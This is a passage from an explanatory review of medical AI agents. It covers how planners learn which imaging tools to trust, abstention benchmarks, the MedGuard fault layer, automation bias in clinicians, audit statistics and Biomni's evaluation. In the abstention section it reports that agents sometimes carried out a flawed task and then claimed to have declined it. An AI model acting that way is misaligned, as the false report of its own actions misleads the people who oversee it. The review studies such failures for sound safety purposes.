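The checker still accepted about one in five wrong glaucoma outputs and rejected 13% to 24% of the correct ones. It also has the same weights as the model that answers, so both may get the same image wrong. A hospital could try a different model as the checker, or compare the output with that of a second segmentation tool, as LesionAgent does.

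### Learning which tool to trust

Two tools that do the same job often give conflicting answers, and an agent with no record of their past accuracy may accept the answer with the longer explanation. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) describes TEA-CXA, a chest X-ray agent that learns from experience. Its planner is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model several generations old. Its two tools, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, are medical vision-language models that answer questions about images.

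During training, the planner sends each question to the tools. If their outputs conflict, it is instructed to pick one at random and answer accordingly. The planner attempts each question several times, and each attempt earns one point for a correct answer, plus 0.1 each for properly formatting the tool calls and the answer. Over many questions, the planner learns through this reinforcement learning which tool tends to be right for each kind of image and question.

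On 618 multiple-choice questions, TEA-CXA scored 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu and 66.7% for MedGemma. When the tools disagreed and one was right, TEA-CXA picked the right one 63.8% of the time. An untrained MedRAX-style agent with the same planner and tools did so 57.5% of the time.

By a rough estimate from the published percentages, exactly one tool was right on 174 questions. TEA-CXA chose the correct tool on 111 of them, while always trusting Lingshu would have been correct on about 98. Choosing the correct tool whenever there was one would have given an overall score of about 82.5%, so TEA-CXA achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. Both tools were wrong on about 108 other questions, so choosing between them could not help there.

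#### Combining six tools

A method from May 2026 combines more tools. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained the same planner model to use six chest X-ray classifiers and other specialist models. For each image and disease, the planner calls tools and then gives its own probability that the disease is present. Its reward has three parts:

```
Probability:  1 - (p - y)²    where p is its probability and y is 1 if the disease is present, else 0
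Override:     +0.1 if it is right and the majority of the tools is wrong
              -0.1 if it is wrong and the majority is right
Format:       +0.1 if the answer follows the required format
```

If the disease is present and the planner gives it a probability of 0.8, the first part of the reward is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. If most of the tools had missed the disease, overriding them would add 0.1 to the reward. Training also uses extra examples on which the tools disagree, because the planner learns little about which tools to trust when all of them are correct.

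The trained planner averaged 82.2% accuracy across six datasets, compared with 74.7% for the best single tool and 77.6% for a majority vote. It also beat the vote on all four datasets it had not been trained on, though by only 0.1 points on one of them. A newer medical vision-language model with 27 billion parameters scored 78.9% without any tools, so a hospital considering a combination of older tools should first compare it with a single recent model.

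Most of the benefit came from the first few tools. On three of the datasets, average accuracy was 70.3% with a limit of one tool per case, 77.6% with three and 77.8% with all six. The F1 score, which gives more weight to rare diseases, still rose slightly between three and six tools, from 0.543 to 0.558.

Both methods need many cases with known answers and learn about particular versions of the tools. Huai and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of the same benchmark, so their planner's knowledge of the tools may not carry over to another hospital's scanners. If a supplier updates one of the tools, the planner's knowledge of it may be out of date.

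### Declining to act

If an agent cannot tell which output is right, it should say so and stop. Current agents are not good at this. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office, travel and similar tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single flaw that should make the agent decline or ask for clarification, such as a failed tool or two contradictory records. The agent passes only if it completes the sound task and declines the flawed one, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero.

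The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (since succeeded by Gemini 4), passed 59.5% of the pairs. Tool failures were among the easier flaws, with a best score of 76.1%. Conflicting evidence was the hardest, and no model passed more than 40.0% of those pairs, which suggests that medical agents may do poorly when their tools disagree. When a flaw appeared only while the agent was working, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the relevant tool output, so missing the warning sign was usually not the problem. In 2.6% of all runs on flawed tasks, the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined.

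There is less medical evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) includes a check of 49 altered medical questions. Human annotators judged that a clinician would abstain from answering 38 of them, for example to order more tests. The model abstained on only five of those 38, and did so unnecessarily on two others. When a model abstains, the clinician must still resolve the case. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians with no model.

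### Faults in patient records

A false finding can lead an agent to a wrong answer, and an agent that can write to a patient's record may also leave a duplicate order or an entry for the wrong person. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark of tool faults and a protective layer that sits between the agent and its tools. The benchmark, MedToolFault, has 255 tasks in a simulated record system, 60 of which require the agent to write to the system. It introduces six kinds of fault, and the protective layer, MedGuard, has a response to each.

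| Fault | What the agent experiences | What MedGuard does |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The system rejects a search term that used to work | Reads the system's documentation and corrects the request |
| Temporary outage | An error message | Tries again a limited number of times |
| Old or incomplete data | An outdated result | Fetches the main record, including any further pages |
| Wrong patient | Another person's results | Checks the patient's identifier and searches again |
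| Conflicting sources | A preliminary value from a temporary store | Keeps only final, amended or corrected values |
| Uncertain write | A timeout that does not reveal whether the system saved the entry | Compares the record before and after |

A run counts as a *safe success* if the answer is correct and the agent made every required change and no forbidden ones. Zhan and colleagues tested eight small open models, one of them in two settings. On tasks that a model could complete when there were no faults, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults. MedGuard raised safe success on those tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

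Simple retries after a timeout are dangerous. Suppose an agent's order for a blood test times out. If the system did not save the order, the agent has to send it again, but if the system did save it, a second attempt creates a duplicate. In 60 cases where the system had saved the entry, Qwen3-8B created five duplicates by itself and 51 when the harness simply retried. With MedGuard, none of the models created any duplicates.

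But unsafe record states became more common for some models. The table shows five of the eight models, with unsafe states counted out of 202 runs with faults on tasks that required the agent to write.

| Model | Safe success with faults: alone, then with MedGuard | Unsafe states: alone, then with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2%, 75.9% | 36, 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5%, 75.6% | 73, 48 |
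| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5%, 46.0% | 67, 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6%, 13.5% | 125, 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7%, 14.1% | 22, 71 |

MedGuard helps writes to the record go through but does not check whether the agent should have made them, so with a weak model, more wrong entries probably get through too. Llama and Phi completed few tasks even without faults, so they would be poor choices for this work anyway. However, unsafe states also rose for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, which had the highest safe success of all.

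In a follow-up test, MedGuard's code worked better than a written checklist for handling faults. Qwen3.5-9B's safe success rate with faults was 53.8% on its own, 51.2% with the checklist and 71.8% with MedGuard. Ministral and GPT-OSS-20B also did much better with MedGuard than with the checklist. But on 100 questions about real, de-identified records, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist for any of the four models tested.

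A safeguard can also reduce unsafe states by preventing the agent from finishing its work. On one additional set of tasks, MedGuard cut Qwen3.5-9B's unsafe states from 12 to zero, but the number of successful runs among the 732 with faults fell from 481 to 297. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent no longer had the details it needed to correct its requests and kept repeating them. Passing on the original message might prevent this, but the team did not test that change.

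MedGuard's check on writes also assumes that a saved entry appears in the record immediately and that nobody else is writing to the record at the same time. When the system delayed showing a saved entry, all four models tested with MedGuard failed in all 60 runs. When another user added a similar entry at the same moment, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs, up from three without MedGuard. Both situations can arise in a busy hospital. It would be more dependable for the record system itself to confirm which request created each entry, which Zhan and colleagues suggest for future work.

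## Reviewing outputs and auditing errors

MedGuard could stop an agent from entering the same order twice, but it did not check whether the order was right for the patient. People have to make that judgement. They can approve an action before the agent carries it out, check a result before anyone uses it, and audit a sample of cases afterwards.

| Task | Who does it | What they must see | Which cases |
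|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an action | The clinician responsible for the patient | The exact entry, order or message, the patient's identity, the current record and any conflicting source | Every action that changes a record, reaches another person or is hard to undo |
| Check a result | A clinician who could have produced it without the agent | The original images or records, the outlines and measurements, and earlier results | Every result that will affect a patient's care |
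| Audit a sample | Someone who neither built the agent nor reviewed those cases | The full log, including what the reviewer saw and changed, and later findings on the patient | A random sample, extra cases from rare groups, and every reported harm |

One person may do more than one of these jobs, but doing one does not replace the others. In the invented liver case, a radiologist who confirms the June outline has checked a result. If the agent then proposes cancelling the next scan, someone still has to approve that. An audit would come too late to help this patient, but it can reveal faults that show up only across many cases, such as the trimmed outlines from one make of scanner.

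Fan and colleagues report that studies of medical agents assess clinician oversight less consistently than they assess accuracy. Much of the evidence on human review therefore comes from clinicians using simpler AI tools.

### Approving actions

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested automatic checks at the point where a human would approve an agent's work. In a simulated radiology department, six agents wrote documents such as drafts for tumour board meetings and updates on recommended follow-up scans. The 48 cases were invented, and most also had a version with a misleading statement in an outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the chest. The agents included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which now has a successor.

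| Checks before each action | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a language model as checker | 13.2% |

In one run, a CT scan showed an unexpected clot in a patient's lungs, and nobody had yet told the treating doctor. The agent recorded this correctly but added that someone had passed on another finding, which came from the previous day's X-ray. A reader could have concluded that the doctor already had the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. Such rules can check where a statement came from, but not whether a plausible statement from outside the hospital is true, so human approvers should concentrate on checking those statements.

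Fifty-five percent of the high-severity errors arose when the agent reported a task as complete, for instance without first asking about a contradiction between two documents. A clinician who approves the document but lets the agent close the task would miss these errors. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that a person confirm before a task closes.

The rules and the checker blocked 595 actions over 546 runs, and 404 of those blocks (68%) were unnecessary. The agents could revise a blocked action, so task success did not measurably fall. If every block had gone to a clinician instead, the system would have interrupted clinicians needlessly about three times for every four runs. People who see that many false alarms may start approving requests without reading them.

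### Automation bias

Clinicians who check AI output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). As RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard system for categorising breast findings. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for all three groups of readers:

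| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not include unaided reading. Correct suggestions probably helped some readers, so the harm from wrong ones may be smaller than the 60-point drop in the inexperienced group. The system was also simulated, and in the main set it was wrong far more often than a tool in routine use should be.

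Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of ratings, down from 63.3%. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each rate is based on only 30 ratings.

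Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model several generations old. Doctors offered recommendations without deliberate errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

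Checking drafts can be just as unreliable. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the error adequately, and doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

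Relying on AI can still improve decisions overall. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists who received support from the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 128 of 500 brain MRI diagnoses. These changes corrected 104 errors and introduced 24 new ones, raising the radiologists' accuracy from about 77% to 93%.

### When review works

Some reviewers are more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a commercial AI system or another radiologist. The odds that the second reader would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Second readers also made more corrections when they knew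 whether the first reader was a person or software.

The counts for all first readers together show which errors the second readers corrected:

| First reading | Second reader made it right | Second reader left it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer (52) | 20 (38%) | 32 |
| False alarm (394) | 193 (49%) | 201 |

Second readers were also sometimes too sceptical of the AI, dismissing 13 cancers that it had correctly marked. Review raised the AI's specificity (the share of healthy breasts it cleared) from about 72% to 80%, but its sensitivity (the share of cancers it found) only from about 84% to 85%. A radiologist can check a false alarm by inspecting the box the AI drew on the image, but has to search the whole mammogram to find a cancer the AI missed.

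People also do much better when their task is specifically to find errors. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers inserted mistakes into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. Another review, *For the record*, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But proofreading a report is easier than checking an agent's measurement, because the reviewer can spot many of the errors from the text alone.

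### The arithmetic of review

Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. The other 40% get through, so 5% × 0.4 = 2% of the outputs are still wrong after review. If reviewers defer more to the agent, the result changes quickly:

| Errors that reviewers catch | Outputs still wrong | Number per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 60% | 2.0% | 200 |
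| 30% | 3.5% | 350 |
| 10% | 4.5% | 450 |

The doctors in the patient-message study caught 25% to 35% of the errors, which is close to the 30% row in the table. The radiologists who proofread reports would be at or above the table's highest rate.

A more accurate agent can leave patients no safer if it makes reviewers less careful. If the agent's error rate fell from 5% to 3%, but reviewers then caught only 30% of errors instead of 60%, the share of outputs with uncaught errors would rise slightly, from 2% to 2.1%.

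Reviewers also introduce errors. The full formula is:

```
Wrong after review = e × (1 - c) + (1 - e) × s

e = share of outputs that are wrong before review
c = share of those errors that reviewers catch
s = share of correct outputs that reviewers make wrong
```

In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers changed 68 of 1,314 correct first readings (5.2%) to wrong ones. If reviewers made correct outputs wrong at that rate and corrected 60% of the wrong ones, review would raise the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 6.9%. Such a review could still be worthwhile, because most of the 68 new errors were false alarms, which usually do less harm than a missed cancer. The 5.2% rate would probably differ in ordinary screening, because so many of the women in this study had cancer.

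Assuming a 5% error rate is not especially pessimistic. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentence errors in 12.3% of AI-written reports and in 11.0% of reports by other radiologists. The human rate matters because radiologists' reports are the alternative to an agent's. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 800 consecutive emergency reports contained 117 errors, most commonly omissions.

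If 5% of outputs are wrong and two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, 0.8% of outputs would still be wrong after both reviews, provided the reviewers miss errors independently. The actual share is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same faint lesion. A hospital can measure its own catch rate by giving clinicians old cases with planted errors, including omissions, on a training copy of the system.

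### Helping reviewers find errors

In an independent first reading, the clinician records an answer before seeing the agent's. In the liver case, the radiologist would measure the June tumour before the software showed the agent's measurement of 33 mm. This prevents the agent's number from influencing the radiologist's first judgement. The log keeps both values, so the hospital can later count how often clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one. This method takes the most time, so a hospital could limit it to high-risk decisions and a random share of the rest.

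**Links to the image.** Each measurement should link to the image slice it came from, which should open with the outline hidden. Checking has to be easy because people defer more to outputs that are hard to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The same review notes that visual or written reasons for an AI's decision do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers, so they are a poor substitute for checking the image. Checking the image can still miss some errors, because an outline can look perfect when the voxel spacing, and so the measurement, is wrong.

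If two segmentation tools measure the same lesion at 33 mm and 41 mm, the reviewer should see both outlines, because an average of 37 mm would hide the disagreement. LesionAgent already warns its planner when two outlines differ too much, and the same warning could go to the radiologist. Eminovic and colleagues propose a similar flag for text statements that conflict with another source.

None of these displays shows what the agent left out. *For the record* points out that omissions are hard to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The harness could list the scans in the record that the agent never opened. In the liver case, that list would include the May scan, which changes the answer from stable disease to progression.

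### Does full review remove the time saved?

If a clinician has to read the entire scan again to check an agent, it is reasonable to ask what the agent was for. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and found that the effects on time were mixed. They judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* and *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* add further measurements. The times below are averages per case:

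| Task | Without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading brain MRI | 61 s | 53 s | Huang and colleagues |
| Editing the impression (the report's conclusion) | 12.2 s | 18.3 s | Huang and colleagues |
| Reading chest X-rays, with a draft report | 34.2 s | 19.8 s | *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation* |
| Reading chest X-rays that the AI marked as normal | 13.1 s | 10.8 s | *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation* |
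| Reading chest X-rays with findings | 18.4 s | 18.6 s | *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation* |
| Reporting brain tumour MRI, one neuroradiologist | 86 s | 56 s | *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting* |

The large time saving from chest X-ray drafts comes from a study whose corresponding author worked for the model's developer. The brain tumour figures cover 30 cases. The chest X-rays without draft reports are more informative because there were 18,680 of them. The AI saved time only on those it marked as normal, which are also the cases where a missed abnormality would go unnoticed if the radiologist looked less carefully. We can't tell from the timings alone whether that happened.

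Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true findings from the false, while a draft report saves time and effort.

Checking an agent's output is faster than doing the work for some tasks but not all. Checking an outline usually takes less time than drawing one, and checking a blood result against the record takes less time than finding it. But a radiologist has to read the scan to check that it contains no other tumour. An agent can save the radiologist time on measuring, retrieving and writing, but it doesn't replace that search. A hospital that schedules ten seconds for a check that needs three minutes is in effect using the agent without review.

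Hospitals can also avoid creating unnecessary work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system that generated an AI-drafted reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages received no reply. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Drafting replies only on request would have spared them from reading many of the unused ones.

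### What the log must contain

An auditor needs enough information to reconstruct a case months later, after the models and perhaps the staff have changed. MedOpenClaw's log, which lets people replay a run in the viewer, is a good starting point, but a hospital also needs a record of the review.

| What to store | In the liver case |
|---|---|
| Request | The doctor's question, the time and the full prompt |
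| Inputs | Identifiers for the March and June series, with a checksum (a code that reveals any change to a file) |
| Versions | The planner, prompt, harness, wrappers and every tool |
| Calls | Each tool, its arguments, output, errors and retries, in order |
| Files | Both outlines, as well as the diameters |
| Retrieved text | The copy of RECIST that the agent read |
| Answer | The agent's text before anyone edited it |
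| Review | What the radiologist opened, changed and signed, and when |
| Consequences | What went into the record, and any later correction |

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, and Roy and colleagues found explanations that left out a conflict. The log also contains a lot of patient information, so the hospital has to restrict access to it as strictly as to the medical record.

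### Tracing an error to its source

Suppose the agent reported stable disease in June and a later review finds that the tumour had grown enough to count as progression. The auditor can work through the log in this order:

1. **Input:** Did the request and the record include the right patient and all the relevant scans?
2. **Arguments:** Did the planner pass the correct series, target and type of measurement?
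3. **Tool:** Given correct arguments, did the tool and its wrapper return a correct outline with the correct spacing?
4. **Planner:** Did it choose suitable tools, read their outputs correctly and mention any warnings?
5. **Reviewer:** Did the radiologist have the evidence needed to notice the error, and did they open it?

An audit may find more than one fault. For example, the tool may have outlined a cyst by mistake, the planner may have ignored a warning that two outlines disagreed, and the radiologist may have signed the report without opening either outline. To test whether correcting one fault would have prevented the error, the auditor can correct that item and replay the rest. If the agent reports progression after a radiologist's outline replaces the tool's, a correct outline from the tool would have prevented the error. The planner may answer differently each time, so the auditor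 should replay the case several times with the stored outputs.

Audits need to examine the reviewer's part in an error just as carefully. If a radiologist makes a mistake while signing 40 reports in an hour, using software that takes six clicks to reach an outline, the hospital helped cause that mistake.

Eminovic and colleagues show how such tracing can identify the right fix. In cases with a misleading document, the agents had opened that document in 83% of runs, and just as often in runs without a serious error. They cited it as the source for 58% of their false written statements. Most agents had therefore read the misleading statement and believed it, so a rule forcing them to open every document would not have helped. MiniMax M3, however, had not opened the document before 28 of its 41 serious errors, so such a rule might help that agent.

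### Grading severity

Counting errors without grading them treats a spelling mistake like a missed cancer. Eminovic and colleagues used high, medium and low grades, and defined a high-severity error as one that could have an immediate consequence for the patient's care. A hospital could use the following scheme:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Could immediately lead to wrong or delayed care | The report gives stable disease when the tumour has progressed |
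| Medium | Could mislead someone later, but is unlikely to change care now | The diameter is 4 mm too large, and the response category is still correct |
| Low | Unlikely to affect care | The report describes the same tumour twice |

Three radiologists in the study agreed on the severity of each case's typical error before the main runs, so the agents' results could not influence the grades. Auditors of real cases can get part of this protection by grading an error before they learn what happened to the patient. They should record potential and actual harm separately. The false report of stable disease is a high-severity error even if a radiologist catches it before the patient is harmed.

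The grade should also reflect how far an error spread. Eminovic and colleagues raised the grade by one level if the agent had forwarded the document to someone else. When they tried other grading rules, the error rates were lower but the differences between safeguards were similar. Two hospitals can therefore compare their rates of serious errors only if they use the same rules.

### Choosing cases for an audit

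A simple random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate but contains few unusual cases. If 1% of an agent's scans come from children, a sample of 300 will include about three. The auditor should therefore draw a fixed number from each important group, such as children, patients with previous surgery, rare scan types and each make of scanner.

When an audit samples rare cases more heavily than routine ones, the overall error rate has to be weighted by the true size of each group. Suppose an agent reads 9,900 routine scans and 100 rare ones. An audit finds errors in 2 of 200 routine scans (1%) and in 10 of 50 rare ones (20%). Pooling the sample gives 12 errors in 250 scans, or 4.8%, which is too high because rare scans make up a fifth of the sample but only 1% of all the scans. The correct estimate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.2%. The hospital should also publish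 the 20% rate for rare scans, since the overall rate doesn't show it.

Automatic scores can help auditors find more errors for the same effort. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), residents checked 920 reports that a language model had converted into a structured format. They flagged 11 for content that was not in the original. All 11 had similarity scores in the lowest 30% for their type of scan, so the residents would have found them all by checking only the reports in that range.

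But a score cannot replace the random sample, because it may miss a fluent report based on the wrong scan, and auditors who look only at flagged cases would not see that report. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) used a language model to flag problems in 638 reports, and radiologists independently evaluated 45 reports to test it. An audit should also include cases that reviewers approved without changes, because automation bias would show up there.

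### What zero errors can prove

Suppose auditors check 300 independent cases and find no harmful error. The true rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three gives a rough upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
p = 0.0099, or about 1%

In general: upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / n
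```

If reviewers find no harmful errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's harmful error rate is about 1%. An agent with a true rate of 1% would still pass this audit about one time in 20, and in a hospital that uses it on 10,000 patients a year, it would make harmful errors in about 100 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without a harmful error. If only 30 of the 300 cases were rare scans, the limit for rare scans is about 10%.

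The rule also assumes that auditors notice every harmful error. If they notice only 80% of these errors, the upper limit for 300 cases rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The rule applies only when they find no errors. Finding one error in 300 cases gives an upper limit of about 1.6%.

Several statements about one patient do not count as separate cases. If the agent opened the wrong scan, its statements about the tumour's size, position, growth and response category could all be wrong for the same reason. This is also why the six harmful passages among 245 in the oncology agent's answers do not give a rate per patient. A standard correction for such clustering is:

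```
Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m - 1) × r)
```

Here m is the number of statements per patient, and r measures how strongly errors in the same patient go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong). For 300 statements about 60 patients, with five each:

| r | Effective sample size | Approximate upper limit after zero errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3% |
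| 1 | 60 | 5% |

The simplest solution is to sample patients and count each one as harmed or not. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* did the first part, sampling patients, in its peer review of 800 X-ray studies from 800 different patients. Eminovic and colleagues ran 1,638 simulations but used the 48 underlying cases as the units of analysis. By contrast, Huang and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study in which many of the 8,580 ratings of AI reports were repeated ratings of the same reports.

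Scans from different patients can also share errors if they came from the same scanner or were processed by the same faulty wrapper. Auditors who sample cases from several scanners, sites and months are less likely to mistake one good week for a low error rate. Their count of clean cases also applies only to the version they examined. If the supplier replaces the segmentation model after 200 clean cases, the auditors can't add those 200 to the clean cases they find with the new model.

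## Deciding whether an agent is ready for research use

An auditor can check patient reports case by case, but a research agent may turn thousands of samples into one result. Other scientists may then build on that result for months before anyone finds a mistake. A laboratory therefore has to decide in advance which work to give the agent and which checks each result must pass.

Biomni, a general-purpose research agent from Stanford University, is a useful case because its developers described how they built and tested it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues presented it in a preprint, *Biomni* (2025), and epocrates reports that *Science* published the work in July 2026. In its first nine months, more than 15,000 scientists used it for 100,000 workflows, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026).

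### How Biomni works

To decide which tools to include, the Biomni team took 100 recent papers from each of the 25 subject areas on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. A language model read these 2,500 papers in chunks and listed the tasks, software and databases the research required. (The preprint's abstract gives "tens of thousands" of publications, but the methods describe 2,500.) The team narrowed the list to about 1,900 recurring tasks, then dropped duplicates and anything a few lines of code could do. Scientists and coding agents turned what was left into 150 tools, including laboratory protocols and specialised AI models.

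Each tool had to pass a test case, which shows that it works on one input but not how it handles unusual data. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed useful older methods by choosing recent papers.

Biomni has one function for each large online database. The planner sends that function a question in plain language, and another language model writes the query. The team downloaded the remaining databases as tables.

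When a user asks a question, the planner writes a numbered plan. A separate language model picks the relevant tools, datasets and software packages, so that the planner doesn't have to read 150 descriptions. The planner then writes code in Python, R or Bash, runs it, reads the output and revises the plan. In the team's realistic tests, the agent averaged 6 to 24 steps, depending on the task, and used at most four of the specialised tools. It therefore does much of its work in code it writes for each task, which is more flexible than fixed tool calls but harder to check.

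The number of tools Biomni can use depends on the version. The 2025 preprint lists 150 tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, and Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), the announcement of the *Science* paper, gives the same numbers. But Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* reports that the product website listed 82 tools, 108 packages and 68 databases at launch. If a paper reports using "Biomni" without giving the version, readers can't be sure which tools the agent had.

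### What the developers tested

The scores below come from the preprint. The language model in the comparisons was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now several generations old.

| Test | Biomni | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, questions about databases | 74.4% | Human experts 74.7%, coding agent 40.8% |
| LAB-Bench, questions about DNA and protein sequences | 81.9% | Human experts 78.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 52 biomedical questions | 17.3% | Coding agent 12.8%, language model alone 6.0% |

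The Biomni team tested the agent on 315 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology skills. The team had already used 45 similar questions to improve Biomni's tools, so the results show how well the agent does on a familiar type of question. The team did no such preparation for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, but Biomni's score of 17.3% is only nine correct answers, about two more than the coding agent got.

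The team also assembled eight tasks closer to real research. Three involve finding the DNA variant behind a trait, the responsible gene in a region of the genome, and the gene behind a patient's symptoms. Two involve diagnosing a rare disease and choosing an existing drug to treat one. The other three are choosing genes for a CRISPR experiment (which switches genes off or on), labelling cell types, and linking gut or environmental microbes to a condition.

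The preprint reports average relative gains, so an improvement from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% gain. The medians here are calculated from the gains on each task, which are given in the preprint's figure.

| Biomni compared with | Average gain | Median gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without tools | 402.3% | 108% | 1.3% to infinite |
| A coding agent | 43.0% | 19.4% | 3.6% to 180% |
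| Biomni with ReAct planning instead of its own | 20.4% | 8.0% | 0.2% to 93.6% |

One or two tasks account for most of each average gain. The 402.3% average gain over Claude leaves out one task, on which Claude evidently scored zero, making the relative gain infinite. The median gain of 19.4% over a coding agent is a better guide to what a laboratory would get from Biomni's tools and planning, though gains over the coding agent also vary a lot by task.

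The answer keys also limit what the scores mean. For drug choice, Biomni earned credit for agreeing with doctors' off-label prescriptions, but that agreement doesn't show the drugs work. Several other answers were already in published datasets, and Biomni can search PubMed and Google, so it may sometimes have looked up an answer instead of working it out.

The inputs for the eight tasks were text, gene lists and tables of measurements, with no scans or pathology slides. Biomni's software includes an image-processing package, but Huang and colleagues name images as a direction for future work. These results are therefore not evidence that Biomni could, for example, measure tumours across a 5,000-patient imaging study.

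#### Three case studies

In the first case study, a researcher gave Biomni 458 files from 30 people who wore glucose monitors with temperature sensors. The agent inferred meals from rises in glucose and reported that core body temperature rose by an average of 2.19°C after eating, with a median of 1.10°C and a maximum of 15.56°C. But the sensors measured skin temperature. A 15.56°C rise in core temperature would take a person above 52°C, which is fatal. A sensor on the skin could warm up that much when someone comes in from the cold.

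People had followed the agent's code to confirm that its findings came from the data. That check is worth doing, but it evidently did not correct the word "core". Another simple test would be to run the same code around times when nobody ate. If the temperature rise is just as large then, the meals are not the cause.

The second study looked for genes that control skeletal development, using data from about 336,000 cell nuclei. Biomni ran a ten-step analysis in just over five hours and recovered several known relationships. It also presented three regulators as new, including PBX1. But the preprint calls PBX1 "a well-established skeletal regulator" and cites a 2010 paper on it. A literature search for each supposedly new gene would have caught this error.

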